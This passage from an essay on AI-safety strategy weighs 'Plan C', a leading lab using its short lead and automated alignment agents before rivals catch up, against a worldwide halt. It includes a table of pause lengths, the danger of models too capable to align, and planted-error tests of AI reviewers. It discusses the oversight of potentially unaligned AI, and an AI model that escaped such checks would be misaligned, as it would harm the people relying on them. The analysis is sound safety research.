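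The table shows why, with rough estimates of how long different groups could hold back before others caught up. The last column is based on the assumption that agents make alignment research ten times as fast, which is Cotra's guess at how much AI has sped up researchers' work at Anthropic. The real gain would be smaller because experiments also take time and computing power.

| Who slows down | Time before others catch up | Alignment work by people alone | Alignment work with reliable agents |
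|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Under a month | Under a month's worth | Under 10 months' worth |
| The United States | About 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months' worth | 2.5 to 5 years' worth |
| The United States and China, without worldwide enforcement | About 2 years | 2 years' worth | 20 years' worth |
| The whole world | As long as the agreement holds | Possibly decades' worth | Possibly centuries' worth |

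*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's real strategy resembles Plan C and that the company may not have much of a lead to use up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a unilateral American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement might last a couple of years. More recently, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models.

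With reliable agents, the companies in Plan C might fit years of alignment research into their final few months. If automated alignment research had failed outright, they would get only a few months of human work on a problem that people had already struggled with for years. Even checking the result would be hard, since a study as long as METR's 11-week assessment would take up most of a three-month lead.

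Scher and colleagues also warn, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2022, that models capable enough to solve alignment may be too dangerous to build before anyone can align them. A company following Plan C would face this problem after it had already trained its most capable model, with rivals close behind.

Under this plan, rivals' progress also sets the company's deadline. If rivals were about to catch up and the AI still wasn't safe, the company would have to choose between releasing it anyway and letting a less careful company go first. As Buterin describes it, the plan has no condition for giving up if alignment fails. A global halt under Plan A would at least let people keep working without the agents, or choose not to build superintelligence.

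Plan C could still be the best choice if automated alignment research was working but needed a little longer. Companies that favour it could run planted-error tests well before they needed to use up their lead. If their reviewers did badly, they could ask governments for a longer halt while their lead still gave them influence.
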